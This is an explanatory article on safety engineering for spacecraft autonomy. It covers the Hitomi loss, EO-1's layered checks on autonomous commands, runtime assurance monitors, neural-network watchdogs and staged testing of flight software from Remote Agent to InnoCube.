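Operators had changed those settings on 28 February, after the satellite extended a long boom that altered its balance. An employee of a support company had copied a table of numbers from one program to another without knowing that the second program needed negative values changed to positive ones. Six of the 12 non-zero values had the wrong sign. Nobody tested the new settings on a simulator, and JAXA did not notice the omission.

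JAXA explains the effect with simplified numbers. To turn the satellite in the negative direction about one axis, thrusters 2 and 4 should fire for 100 seconds. With the wrong signs, the software calculated these firing times for the four thrusters:

0, −100, 0, −100

To save fuel, it then subtracted the smallest of the four times from all of them. Subtracting −100 adds 100:

100, 0, 100, 0

Thrusters 1 and 3 fired instead, turning the satellite in the positive direction. Each attempt to slow the rotation therefore sped it up. Hitomi probably broke apart at about 10:37. JAXA calculates that the boom would have failed at 90 to 125 degrees a second, depending on the axis, and the bases of the solar panels at 150.

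No telemetry covers those last minutes, but JAXA's explanation is convincing because the wrong numbers exist, simulations with them reproduce the runaway spin, and the calculated breaking speed roughly matches what telescopes later saw.

### What a fallback must not share

Hitomi's Sun check failed because it used the same orientation estimate as the pointing system it was checking, so an error in that estimate made both fail. JAXA's remedy is to judge orientation from independent measurements, such as sun sensor readings or solar panel power, both of which Hitomi was already collecting.

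Even a few shared causes of failure can make a backup much less effective. Suppose a main system and its fallback each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail together one time in 10,000. If one in ten of the main system's failures also disables the fallback, both fail together about one time in 1,000.

The safe hold was more independent. It switched to spare sensors, a spare control computer and spare thrusters. Normal pointing did not use the safe hold's settings, so the wrong signs in them could go unnoticed for almost four weeks. Errors in settings used every day show up quickly, but a fallback may first be used for real in an emergency. JAXA now wants projects to use settings verified before launch, or to run any new ones on a simulator before uploading them.

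The designers had also wanted Hitomi to keep operating after a fault where possible ("fail operational"), to protect observing time. That made sense on New Horizons for nine days, because it had only one chance to observe Pluto, whereas Hitomi could have made its observations a week later. There is a fair case for avoiding needless safe modes, since each one interrupts observing and adds work on the ground, but a sensor with a wider view and a suitable threshold could have reduced the false alarms without removing the check.

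### Finding the fault on board

A spacecraft that could diagnose its own faults might not have to choose between stopping and carrying on blindly. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) have developed a method for this called s-FEAST (Safe Fault Estimation via Active Sensing Tree Search). Caltech's *A New Approach to Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes it as an emergency response that takes over the spacecraft's computing power when unexpected data arrive, then returns control.

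A spacecraft relies on its sensors to know how it is moving, but it can check those sensors only if it already knows how it is moving. Suppose a probe's sensors show it drifting left near an asteroid. Either a thruster has failed and the drift is real, or a sensor is faulty and the probe is not drifting. If the probe only coasts, both explanations may continue to fit the data. Briefly firing the suspect thruster should show which is right, because a dead thruster will not change the probe's speed.

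Say each explanation starts with a probability of 50%, and the speed measurement gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the test shows no change in speed, the probability that the thruster is dead becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

A second test with the same result raises it to almost 99%. But a test firing might also push the probe towards the asteroid. So s-FEAST searches a tree of possible actions and the readings that might follow each, and selects actions likely to reveal the fault while keeping the risk of collision low. With five actions and three possible readings at each step, a search only four steps deep covers 15⁴ = 50,625 possible sequences, which helps explain why the method needs so much computing power.

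The Caltech team tested s-FEAST in simulations and on a model spacecraft floating on a cushion of air above a very flat floor. Touma and colleagues report that it found faults faster and avoided collisions more reliably than methods that relied only on observation or selected each test without planning further ahead. The team also adapted it to a tracked ground vehicle. Caltech reports no test in space. The floor reproduces frictionless motion, but only in two dimensions, and a flight computer may be much slower than the laboratory one.

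Simpler forms of onboard diagnosis and recovery have flown. OSIRIS-REx, the NASA spacecraft that collected a sample from the asteroid Bennu, could detect, isolate and recover from faults on its own, and EO-1 carried an experimental diagnosis program called Livingstone 2. Touma and colleagues want a future lander to do more, including recalibrating a damaged robotic arm without help from Earth. They tested their system with a robotic arm at JPL and introduced the faults themselves, so the tests are weak evidence of how the system would handle an unforeseen fault.

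## Checks on what the deciding software may command

EO-1's fault protection would respond to a danger to the satellite regardless of its cause, but the engineers who built ASE did not want to depend on it. *Safe Agents in Space* (Tran, Chien and colleagues) calls it "not foolproof". CASPER could produce plans that nobody had reviewed, so the team placed checks at every stage between a plan and the hardware.

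### Two hazards and four checks

Experts on each part of the satellite, such as the power supply, the data recorder and the pointing system, studied the commands ASE would use and listed how those commands could do harm. For each hazard, the team considered what operations staff, CASPER, SCL and the flight software could each do to prevent it, and built every safeguard they could with reasonable effort. Tran and colleagues give two examples.

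| Who or what checks | Instrument left on too long | Instrument exposed to the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Operations staff | Find the "off" command after each "on" command and confirm that the gap is short enough | Confirm where the satellite points whenever the instrument covers are open |
| CASPER | Plans "on" and "off" together, within the time allowed | Plans turns only for times when the covers are closed |
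| SCL | Times the instrument and switches it off if it stays on too long | Refuses to start a turn while a cover is open |
| Flight software | Shuts the instrument down if it stays on too long | Puts the satellite into safe mode if a cover is open and the instrument points near the Sun |

The first hazard is overheating. Hyperion could stay on for no more than 19 minutes, and the satellite's other main camera, the Advanced Land Imager, for no more than 60. Engineers call such limits flight rules, meaning constraints the spacecraft must never break.

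If CASPER plans to switch Hyperion off after 15 minutes but the command has no effect, the operations staff and CASPER find nothing wrong with the plan, because it was correct. SCL's timer should then send another "off" command, and if SCL has crashed, the flight software should shut the instrument down. The flight software also monitored Hyperion's temperature and would shut it down if it got too hot, which would help even if the time limit was wrong.

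It is still better to catch an error in the plan, because moving a command hours before it runs disrupts almost nothing, while safe mode stops all observations.

According to Chien and colleagues, before SCL sent a command, it confirmed that the equipment was in the right state and that the command would not pull the voltage too low or drain the battery below a safe reserve. It then read the telemetry, which arrived four times a second, to confirm that the flight software had received the command and, a little later, that the command had worked.

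### A separate processor and a cut-off

EO-1 had two identical processors. The flight software ran on one and ASE ran on the other, which belonged to the data recorder. A crash in ASE, like the one in January 2005, therefore did not stop the software that kept the satellite pointed and powered.

ASE ran on a separate processor but sent its commands to the flight software, so the separation gave no protection against a bad command. All of ASE's commands passed through a small program called the Autonomy Flight Software Bridge, which accepted only a specified set of messages and issued the matching flight software command for each. Operators could instruct the bridge to stop passing on ASE's commands, or to shut down part or all of ASE.

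Fault protection applied to ASE's commands as it did to operators' commands. For example, it was designed to abort any turn that would have pointed the instruments towards the Sun.

Operators could use the cut-off only during one of EO-1's short passes, so it could end a run of bad decisions but would usually come too late to stop the first one. Between passes, the satellite depended on the automatic checks.

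### Three anomalies in flight

Tran and colleagues divide ASE's problems in flight into errors in the model of the satellite, software bugs, operators' actions and hardware faults. Model errors were the most common. Their paper describes four anomalies. One, on 31 January 2005, began with commands that operators had sent. In the other three, ASE's checks responded to a problem that did not exist.

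On 1 April 2004, ASE was to photograph Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, copy the image from the recorder into working memory, and run two detectors, one for ice straight away and one for clouds an hour later. The copy succeeded, but a bug in the flight software's timekeeping code made SCL's check on the copy time out, so SCL recorded a failure. CASPER registered the failure too late to withdraw the ice detector, which it had already committed to running. SCL blocked the ice detector because it required a successful copy. CASPER still had time to delete the cloud detector from the plan.

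ASE did not analyse any images that day, and operators found the warnings at the next pass. To prevent a repeat, Tran and colleagues suggest that SCL check several records before treating a step as failed.

On 15 July 2004, EO-1 was due to transmit all its stored images and then clear the recorder. SCL would not switch on the transceiver, the radio unit, because its voltage and current were not at the correct level. But these readings were meaningful only when the transceiver was on, so the constraint could not be met. Operators started the transmission by hand. The engineers had missed the mistake on the ground because their test system had no transceiver, only simulated readings fixed at the "on" level. They fixed the model by deleting the constraint.

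SCL also did not clear the recorder that day, because the model required a successful transmission first. This second constraint was correct, and it kept the images safe until the operators could step in. A fixed list of timed commands might have erased them on schedule.

On 26 February 2005, after an ordinary observation of Peru, SCL commanded the Advanced Land Imager's cover to close. The cover closed, but the processor was so busy that SCL did not register the change in time and sent the command again. Tran and colleagues were still looking for the cause of the heavy load when they wrote. To fix the problem, they again proposed checking more than one reading. Hyperion's cover, for instance, had one sensor reading that showed whether it was open or closed and another that showed how far it had opened.

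A second reading would help if a sensor failed, but it might not have helped here. If the processor was too busy to update one record, it might well have failed to update the second too. A longer wait, or a check on the reading's age, would address the cause more directly.

Repeating the command did no harm because closing a cover that is already closed changes nothing. Repeating a command such as "fire the thruster for ten seconds" would be dangerous, since a second firing would double the push. Designers therefore have to decide for each command whether software may retry it.

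The April case shows that SCL could block a command that CASPER was too slow to withdraw. Tran and colleagues take it as a demonstration that the layered design kept ASE safe, but running an ice detector on missing data was unlikely to damage the satellite, and none of the four anomalies involved a command that would have damaged it. EO-1's long service could mean that the checks worked well or that ASE rarely produced a dangerous command.

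### Are four layers safer than one?

If each of four checks misses one dangerous error in ten, and they fail independently, the proportion that passes all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000. This is the usual argument for adding layers, though the numbers are invented and, as with a fallback, shared causes of failure would weaken it.

EO-1's layers were not fully independent. Chien and colleagues report that the team used automatic tools to generate SCL's checks on states and resources from CASPER's model. This was sensible because people make mistakes when they copy constraints by hand, as the wrong thruster settings on Hitomi showed. But if the model had given Hyperion's limit as 29 minutes instead of 19, CASPER could have planned a 25-minute observation, and an SCL check generated from the same model would have allowed it.

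| How much SCL shares with CASPER | Dangerous errors that pass all four checks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half of CASPER's misses | At least 1 in 2,000 |
| All of CASPER's misses | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last row, SCL adds no protection against model errors, so the satellite in effect has three checks. SCL could still catch execution errors, such as a command that had no effect, because it compared the plan with fresh telemetry.

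The engineers took the model's limits from EO-1's operations documents and also consulted the documents on fault protection. If a limit in those documents was wrong, the staff who reviewed the plans might have accepted it too. To reduce this risk, the engineers compared ASE's command sequences with ones people had written for the same observations, and with the telemetry from those sequences. Any difference could reveal a constraint missing from the model, although the comparison could not detect a hazard that no past observation had come near.

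More layers also raise more false alarms. If each of four independent checks wrongly blocks one good command in 100, the share that at least one of them blocks is

1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%

The anomalies on EO-1 were of this kind and did little harm. But on a spacecraft with one chance to fire its engine near a planet, a wrongly blocked command could end the mission. An extra layer is worth having if it fails for different reasons from the others and the mission can tolerate its false alarms. A timer and a temperature sensor are much less likely to fail for the same reason than two timers with the same limit.

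### Stopping before another object

EO-1's published limits are mostly fixed, such as the 19-minute limit for Hyperion. When a spacecraft approaches another object, the safe distance depends on its speed, so the limit changes from second to second. Engineers handle this with runtime assurance, a separate monitor that blocks or replaces unsafe commands while the system is operating. By this definition, SCL and EO-1's flight software already provided a form of runtime assurance.

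*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the monitor does not depend on how the main controller reaches its decisions, so the controller may be a person, a conventional program or a neural network. Engineers can verify a simple monitor thoroughly and then change the controller without verifying the monitor again.

The tutorial's best example comes from aviation. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system predicted that the aircraft would hit the ground, rolled its wings level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the desert. This is stronger evidence than EO-1's false alarms because the danger was real.

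Now take a small spacecraft approaching a dead satellite to inspect it. It closes at 0.5 metres a second, and its thrusters can slow it by 0.01 metres a second every second. The distance it needs to stop is

speed² / (2 × braking) = 0.5² / (2 × 0.01) = 12.5 metres

At 12 metres the spacecraft can no longer avoid a collision by braking in a straight line. If the monitor did not act until 5 metres, braking would only reduce the impact speed to about 0.39 metres a second. The monitor therefore has to test whether the spacecraft can still stop, rather than whether it has come too close.

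The figure of 12.5 metres also assumes perfect measurements and instant braking. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026) lists what an approach must allow for: errors in the measured position, movement while the sensors and computer are working, imperfect steering, and the braking distance. The table adds some invented allowances one at a time.

| Allowance | Distance at which braking must be commanded |
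|---|---|
| None | 12.5 metres |
| The true speed may be 0.05 metres a second higher than measured | 15.1 metres |
| Braking starts two seconds late | 16.2 metres |
| The thrusters push forward during those two seconds | 17.4 metres |
| The satellite may be 2 metres closer than measured | 19.4 metres |

A 10% error in speed adds 21% to the braking distance, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. These distances are between the nearest surfaces. If the sensor measures from centre to centre and each spacecraft has a radius of 5 metres, the monitor must command braking at a measured distance of 29.4 metres.

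The allowances have to cover the worst case, but navigation software usually gives a typical error. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* warns that such an estimate is not the limit a safety guarantee requires. If the 0.05 metres a second were one standard deviation of an error with a bell-shaped distribution, the true speed would exceed the estimated speed by more than the allowance about one time in six.

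Large margins do not have to keep the inspector far away. At 0.1 metres a second, it can stop in half a metre before allowances, so it can work close to the satellite if it moves slowly. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, use a rule of this form:

closing speed ≤ √(2 × braking × gap)

The monitor can enforce such a rule by switching to a backup controller, which here would brake at full thrust. It can also filter the command, making the smallest change that satisfies the limits. A filter might cancel the push towards the satellite but allow a sideways movement.

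### When the rules conflict

Dunlap and colleagues tested filters in simulations of five small spacecraft inspecting a sixth. Each inspector had to avoid collisions, keep its sensor pointed away from the Sun, stay within a kilometre of the inspected spacecraft, and follow a path on which it would not hit anything for 500 seconds if its thrusters failed.

In 2,000 simulated cases, one central filter for all five inspectors always satisfied every constraint. Separate filters for each inspector did so in 90.95% of cases. Every failure involved the rule that kept the Sun out of an inspector's view if it turned to look at another inspector. The filters on two spacecraft could each treat the other spacecraft as free to move out of the way when it was not. Without the Sun rule, the separate filters also succeeded in all 2,000 cases.

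Even with no failures in 2,000 random cases, the true failure rate could still be about one in 700. The inspectors also received no commands from a main controller in these cases, so the cases did not test whether the filters could resist a controller that pushed the inspectors towards danger. Dunlap and colleagues did simulate an aggressive controller, and the filters kept the inspectors safe, but the paper includes only a few such runs.

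A filter that enforced the fuel limit by blocking thrust could not enforce the other rules, because steering away from danger takes fuel. Dunlap and colleagues therefore handled the fuel limit by switching to a backup controller, which moved the inspector into an orbit that circled the target without further thrust before the fuel allowance ran out.

Sometimes no command can satisfy every limit, as may happen when a spacecraft has to point its antenna at the Earth, its panels at the Sun and its camera away from the Sun during one turn. McQuinn (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, lets the filter then relax the less important limits. People have to rank the limits beforehand, and if they rank them poorly, the filter could relax the wrong one.

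A monitor can also do harm by intervening needlessly. The designers of the F-16 system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

### Monitoring the neural network itself

A monitor on commands acts only when a command approaches a limit, so it cannot detect that a neural network is performing badly while its commands are still safe. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, combine such a monitor with a watchdog called BetterNet, which examines the network itself.

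As the network processes its inputs, each layer produces numbers called activations. The engineers ran the network in simulation, recorded its activations and measured how well it did the task. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts performance from the activations. The watchdog uses this model and also calculates how much a situation differs from the simulated ones, since its predictions are less reliable in unfamiliar situations. If the predicted performance falls, the spacecraft could switch to a simpler controller that can still do the job. The command monitor would meanwhile enforce the hard limits.

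After ground tests, the team flew the network on a small satellite, where it had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of a chosen direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the Sun moved towards the chosen direction, the network turned the sensor away. This kept the sensor far enough from the Sun, but from about 1,250 seconds into the test it was more than 30 degrees from the chosen direction. When the team ran BetterNet on the flight data, the predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, which would have given nearly six minutes' warning.

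This result is promising, but it comes from a single test, with no false-alarm rate. Simple geometry could have given a similar warning, because the Sun's path is known years ahead and no position of the sensor can meet both requirements when the Sun is within 15 degrees of the chosen direction. The watchdog would be more useful for a failure inside the network that geometry cannot predict, but this flight did not include one. The watchdog also rated the situation as familiar, so the flight did not test how well it recognises unfamiliar ones.

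Hobbs and colleagues leave the command monitor's performance to a later paper. Their results support the watchdog's prediction in one case, but therefore do not yet show that the watchdog and the monitor work well together in orbit.

The monitor's position in the chain of control also affects what it can limit. The network in this test chose where the satellite should point, and other software worked out how to turn it. A monitor that checks the network's choices can replace an unsafe direction, but it cannot directly limit how hard the satellite turns. To limit that, engineers need access to the lower-level software, which may come from another company.

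### "Glass Box at Orbit"

Barma, Sanneboyina and Yadav (2026), in *Glass Box at Orbit*, claim that spacecraft lack a layer that checks an AI system's decisions before they take effect. They argue that fault protection detects a low battery only after the command that drained it has run. They propose a program, Glass Box, that tests each proposed action against six rules on power, temperature, collision risk, battery charge, radiation and the AI's confidence. It can approve the action, block it, or flag it and substitute a safe default.

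EO-1 had such a layer two decades earlier. SCL checked power and battery reserve before sending each command, and the flight software was designed to reject dangerous commands from any source. Barma and colleagues do not cite EO-1. They make the narrower claim that, to their knowledge, no commercial platform for running AI in orbit includes such a layer. This may be true, but they do not survey what those platforms check.

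Parts of the proposal go beyond EO-1. The confidence rule runs the network 20 times with small random changes and rejects its answer if the results are too uncertain, which might detect radiation damage to the network. Barma and colleagues also state their rules in formal logic and report using software to verify that the rules are consistent. This check is useful, but consistent rules can still be wrong for a particular satellite, as SCL's transceiver constraint was.

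Their worked example shows both the idea and its weaknesses. A satellite is three minutes from entering the Earth's shadow. Its panels produce 4.20 watts and its equipment uses 3.70. The AI asks to search an image for wildfires, which would take another 0.52 watts:

4.20 − (3.70 + 0.52) = −0.02 watts

The rule requires a surplus of at least 0.5 watts, so Glass Box sensibly flags the request. Barma and colleagues then say that Glass Box postpones the search by six minutes, until the satellite is back in sunlight, but by then the satellite would have been in shadow for only three minutes. At its altitude of 550 kilometres, the shadow can last about 36 minutes, so unless the orbit barely grazes the shadow, the panels would be producing no power.

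Glass Box calculates its "explainability score" by adding up the weights of the rules that an action satisfies, and the weights total 1. It approves an action only if the action satisfies every rule, so every approved action scores exactly 1. The score therefore cannot help operators understand how one approved decision differs from another, although the accompanying log of measured values could.

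Barma and colleagues acknowledge that they have no hardware results and that their rules are fixed for one imagined mission. Their proposal is a reasonable outline of a command monitor, but the evidence that such monitors can run on a satellite comes from elsewhere, including EO-1.

### What can pass every check

A monitor depends on accurate measurements. If the inspector's sensor reads 30 metres when the satellite is 10 metres away, the monitor will allow a fatal command. The 2021 tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues recommends testing whether incoming data are plausible. At 0.5 metres a second, for example, the distance cannot fall by 10 metres in one second, so the software could reject a sudden jump of that size. A slow drift would pass this test because each reading is close to the last. A second sensor of a different kind offers better protection, but the software must then choose between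 them when their readings differ, and on Hitomi it chose the wrong one.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate model of the spacecraft's motion. If a thruster delivers half its expected force, the stopping distance doubles from 12.5 to 25 metres, and a monitor that assumes full force will intervene too late.

Each layer can enforce only the rules that someone thought to include. The experts who reviewed EO-1 listed exposure of instruments to the Sun as a hazard, so the team could protect against it in four ways. None of the six rules in Glass Box covers where the satellite points, so a command to aim an open camera at the Sun could satisfy them all until something overheated. Having reviewers from different specialities makes such a gap less likely, but they cannot prove that their list is complete.

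Finally, an action can be safe but useless. For example, a satellite could photograph empty ocean all week without breaking a flight rule. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes the same point about road vehicles, whose monitors mostly test for collisions and for staying on the road. It proposes also testing whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget. CASPER similarly checked that taking an image today would leave enough memory for one tomorrow, but such tests cannot show whether either image is worth having.

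A monitor may even hide the problem. If the inspector's controller keeps commanding too fast an approach, the monitor will keep stopping it, and the spacecraft may hover at a safe distance until its fuel runs low, without taking a useful picture. Operators could notice this by counting how often the monitor intervenes, a measure that Hobbs and colleagues recommend in their tutorial for comparing designs.

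## Testing autonomy before giving it control

A monitor can stop a dangerous command, but it can't improve a poor controller's decisions, so engineers also test the controller before they let it command anything. A fixed command sequence is fairly easy to test, because the spacecraft will run the same commands in the same order as the simulator did. Software that makes choices is harder to test, because each choice changes the conditions for the next. If a planner drops an image on Monday, it has more free memory on Tuesday and may accept a request it would otherwise have refused.

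### Why recorded data are not enough

Suppose a controller has to point a camera at a target. Each second, it corrects the pointing error by a fixed multiple, k, and the correction takes full effect before the next second:

new error = old error − k × old error

If a controller corrects by k times the error at each step, then with k = 0.5 an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. An engineer uses a recording of this run to test a second controller, with k = 2.5. Given the recorded errors, the second controller outputs corrections of 25, 12.5 and 6.25 degrees. These are all in the right direction and shrink with the error, so nothing looks badly wrong. On a real satellite, the same controller would turn an error of 10 degrees into −15, then 22.5, then −33.75, and the swings would keep growing. This doesn't show up in the test because the recorded errors stay the same whatever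 the new controller commands.

Hobbs and colleagues write that spacecraft testing often relies on recorded data of this kind and mostly checks that the code runs correctly on the flight computer. They want every stage of testing to be closed-loop. In a closed-loop test, the software's commands go to a simulator, which calculates how the spacecraft would move and returns the result as the next input.

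Engineers also distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it does what its users need. On EO-1, testing that CASPER never left Hyperion on for more than 19 minutes was verification, while finding out whether that limit was short enough to prevent overheating was validation. A system can pass verification and still fail validation. In July 2004, for example, SCL refused to switch on EO-1's transceiver because it was correctly enforcing a constraint that made no sense.

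### Remote Agent, May 1999

Even closed-loop tests can miss a fault that depends on timing. Remote Agent, the NASA software that ran Deep Space One for a few days in 1999, had a planner, an executive and a fault-diagnosis program called Livingstone. Together they controlled the probe's ion engine, camera and orientation. The team planned to simulate faults during the experiment to see how the software would recover.

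On 18 May, Remote Agent failed to turn off the ion engine when it should have. Two threads of the executive (parts of the program that run at the same time) were in deadlock, each waiting for the other. One thread would check for new information and, if there was none, sleep until a signal woke it. If the signal came between the check and the sleep, the thread missed it and stayed asleep.

According to the developers, this had not happened once in thousands of chances on the ground. Some invented numbers show why that is not surprising. If the signal falls into the gap one time in 10,000, the probability that 5,000 chances never reveal the fault is

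0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 61%

More testing would have been a slow way to find the error that stopped Remote Agent in flight. In 1997, Klaus Havelund, Michael Lowry and John Penix of NASA's Ames Research Center had tried formal analysis on part of its executive. They wrote a simplified model of the code and used a program called a model checker to work through the possible orders of events, including very unlikely ones. It found five errors, and the developers agreed that testing would not have caught them. One had the same pattern as the later in-flight error, which was in a neighbouring part of the executive that the group had not modelled.

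The team traced the deadlock within a day. Overnight, it wrote a correction and a new six-hour experiment to cover the remaining objectives. The mission's managers accepted the experiment but would not send up the correction, because nobody had tested it enough and they had almost no evidence about what it might do. They had good evidence that the deadlock was rare, and judged it unlikely to recur within six hours. The shorter experiment ran on 21 May and met the remaining objectives.

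### How EO-1's engineers tested the model

EO-1 had been flying for more than two years when ASE began to run on it, so the engineers could check the model used by CASPER and SCL against many commands that had worked and the telemetry those commands had produced.

Tran and colleagues describe how the engineers lined up old telemetry with the commands to see exactly when each part of the satellite had changed state. The engineers also played the telemetry into a copy of ASE on the ground, as if the satellite were carrying out the commands at that moment. The model matched the records only after several rounds of corrections. Specialists in areas such as navigation and instrument operations then reviewed the results, and a mixed group met to check the model itself for wrong values and assumptions.

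The test plan also covered more than past operations. Some tests checked that the software enforced each safety constraint. Others tried a representative sample of the possible settings, ran randomly generated but normal operations, or made the simulated satellite behave unpredictably.

Chien and colleagues list the computers available for this work:

| Test system | Number | How closely it matched the satellite |
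|---|---|---|
| Sun workstations | 5 | Could test the model but not the timing |
| Linux computers | 7 | The same |
| PowerPC computers | 10 | Ran the satellite's operating system |
| EO-1 flight testbeds | 3 | Ran the flight software on the same type of processor as the satellite |

Each new version, or build, had to pass a set number of runs on one kind of system before moving to the next. A build typically needed about 100 whole-system tests on workstations, each covering a few hours to a week of operations. Finding and fixing problems could raise the total to several hundred runs, so testing one build took weeks or months.

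The workstations could simulate operations faster than real time, but the two more realistic kinds of system could not. Testing a week of operations on a flight testbed took a week, so 100 of these tests, divided among all three testbeds, would have taken 33 weeks. The engineers therefore had to do most of their testing on machines that could not reproduce the satellite's timing. This is probably partly why timing caused problems in flight. For example, a busy processor made SCL close an instrument cover twice.

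### Eighteen months of small steps

Between March 2003 and September 2004, the team gave ASE control of EO-1 a little at a time.

| Date | What ASE did on the satellite |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | Looked for clouds in images |
| May 2003 | Tested the path for sending commands |
| July 2003 | Ran commands that CASPER had generated on the ground |
| August 2003 | Tested loading new software and switching to it |
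| October 2003 | Took a calibration image and transmitted data on its own |
| January–February 2004 | Took science images and transmitted them on its own |
| April 2004 | Analysed images and ordered further observations |
| September 2004 | Ran for 100 hours |

In March 2003, a mistake by the cloud detector could produce a wrong result but could not cause a wrong command. In July, ASE sent real commands, but people could read them all beforehand. This was a good test of the connection between ASE and the flight software, but it did not test onboard planning. CASPER's autonomy was then extended from a routine calibration image to science images, and finally to observations that nobody had requested. Each step added only a few new functions, so engineers would have had few to check if something had gone wrong.

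The long run in September tested for faults that can take days to appear. A program that fails to release a little memory after each plan may work for an hour but crash after three days. CASPER's telemetry included its memory use so that engineers could spot such a leak. In August, Chien and colleagues had expected to build up to a full week, but their list of milestones records 100 hours, a little over four days.

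In flight, CASPER reported each repair it made to the plan and each value that differed from its prediction, and engineers could use these reports to reproduce its decisions on a testbed on the ground. To do so, they had to recreate the plan it had started from, because the satellite could not send down the planner's full state. The reports left out the options CASPER had rejected, but more detailed log files recorded them.

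None of this prevented the crash of January 2005, which came from an error in a new version. The reliability of a new build has to be established again, at least for the parts that changed, because eighteen months of good performance by older builds is only indirect evidence about it.

Livingstone 2, a later version of the diagnosis program on Remote Agent, joined ASE as an experiment. It was meant to track several possible explanations for a fault at once, which the 1999 flight had not demonstrated. It could diagnose faults but not respond to them, so a wrong diagnosis could mislead engineers but could not make the satellite do anything. Testing this way provides evidence at little risk, but it does not show what would have happened if the satellite had acted on the diagnosis.

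### The trust gap

A neural network is harder to review than CASPER's model because it has no table of constraints that sets out what it will do. Many networks that control spacecraft are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score called a reward, and gradually adjusts the network to increase it. This takes thousands to millions of simulated runs, so the simulator must be simple enough to run quickly. The network may then learn to rely on something true only in the simulator.

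Hobbs and colleagues describe a "trust gap" in which nobody wants to fly a controller that has had little testing, but the controller can't get the testing it needs without flying. A European project called HOPAS ran into a similar problem. It planned to have a learned controller adjust the pointing commands on OPS-SAT, a small European Space Agency satellite, but the full control loop ran only in simulation and ground tests.

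Formal analysis is less useful for neural networks than it was for Remote Agent. Hobbs and colleagues consider existing methods impractical for complex spacecraft control because they work only for small problems and short periods. They instead propose a series of tests, each using more real equipment than the last.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Nothing | Poor design, and rare failures that a search can find |
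| Detailed simulation | Nothing, but engineers check the model against spacecraft data | Unexpected effects between subsystems |
| Processor in the loop | The flight computer | Problems with timing and messages |
| Hardware in the loop | Also control electronics, motors or sensors | Differences between real and simulated equipment |
| Robotic emulation | Moving models on robot arms, drones or air bearings | Trouble with noise, cameras or physical contact |
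| Flight | Everything | Whatever the other stages missed |

Robotic emulation can be a harsh test because scaling down the distances magnifies the robot's positioning errors. If one metre in the laboratory represents 1,000 metres in space, a robot arm that misses its position by one centimetre produces an error of ten metres in the simulated orbit. A controller that copes with such errors can tolerate a lot of noise, though not necessarily the kind it will meet in space.

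### From thousands of simulations to one flight

Hobbs and colleagues used these stages for the network that later kept a sensor pointed in a chosen direction and away from the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor, and eight with a duplicate of the satellite's control board. They skipped robotic emulation because the network did not use a camera.

The few processor tests revealed an error in how the software calculated the directions it sent to the pointing system. They also showed that the network issued new directions too often, before the satellite had settled from the last turn. As in the example with k = 2.5, a recording would probably have hidden the second problem, because a recorded satellite settles at the same time whatever the network commands.

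Eight hardware tests are too few to say much about how often the network would fail. A controller that fails in 31% of situations would still pass eight independent tests in a row about one time in 20:

0.69⁸ ≈ 0.05

The thousands of simulations can detect much rarer failures, but only those that the simulator can reproduce. The team had also not yet injected faults, such as a broken sensor, into its hardware tests.

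In orbit the network behaved much as it did in ground tests. The difference in orientation was usually under five degrees, and largest while the satellite was settling after a big turn. But the team produced the published comparison after the flight, starting each ground test system from the conditions the satellite had met. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the simulators reproduced the satellite's motion, but weaker evidence that anybody could have forecast the flight. Hobbs and colleagues call an exact forecast nearly impossible, because nobody knows the starting conditions precisely days ahead. They suggest using ground tests to find trends and the likely range of performance.

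### InnoCube, 2025

InnoCube is a 4.2-kilogram satellite that the University of Würzburg developed with the Technical University of Berlin and launched in January 2025. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that turns the satellite. Once a second, the network receives 39 numbers, including the pointing error, the rotation rate and the speeds of the three reaction wheels, and returns a torque for each wheel.

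The team trained the network entirely in simulation. The reward rose as the satellite approached its target and fell if it spun too fast. To keep the network from depending on one exact model, the team varied details such as the satellite's mass distribution and sensor errors. The final round of training alone took a billion steps, or about 32 years at one step per second.

The first test in orbit took place on 30 October 2025, during a pass of about nine minutes in which operators controlled the experiment live. The network turned the satellite by about 149 degrees and came within one degree of the target on every axis after 114 seconds. It did so under limits it had not been trained with. In training, the wheels could reach 16,400 revolutions a minute, but shortly before the test the team tightened the safety limits, and the software held the wheels to 1,000 on two axes and 500 on the third.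 The team then retrained the network to work within these limits.

The real wheels also had faults that the simulator left out. A wheel could fail to respond to commands for up to 20 seconds after being switched on, and at low speeds it sometimes stuck and then jumped. On 8 December, one wheel stopped responding for several seconds at a time, and the satellite needed 132 seconds to settle. Djebko and colleagues could have added these faults to the simulator and retrained the network, but they chose not to because they wanted to see whether it could handle conditions absent from its training.

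On 17 December the network made seven turns in a row, six of them the same 120-degree turn. It came within a degree of the target each time, as it had in simulation, but took an average of 66 seconds instead of the simulated 34. The delay was harmless on InnoCube, but a turn that took twice as long as expected would have spoiled the observation on CogniSAT-6, which had at most 90 seconds to look ahead, decide and turn back.

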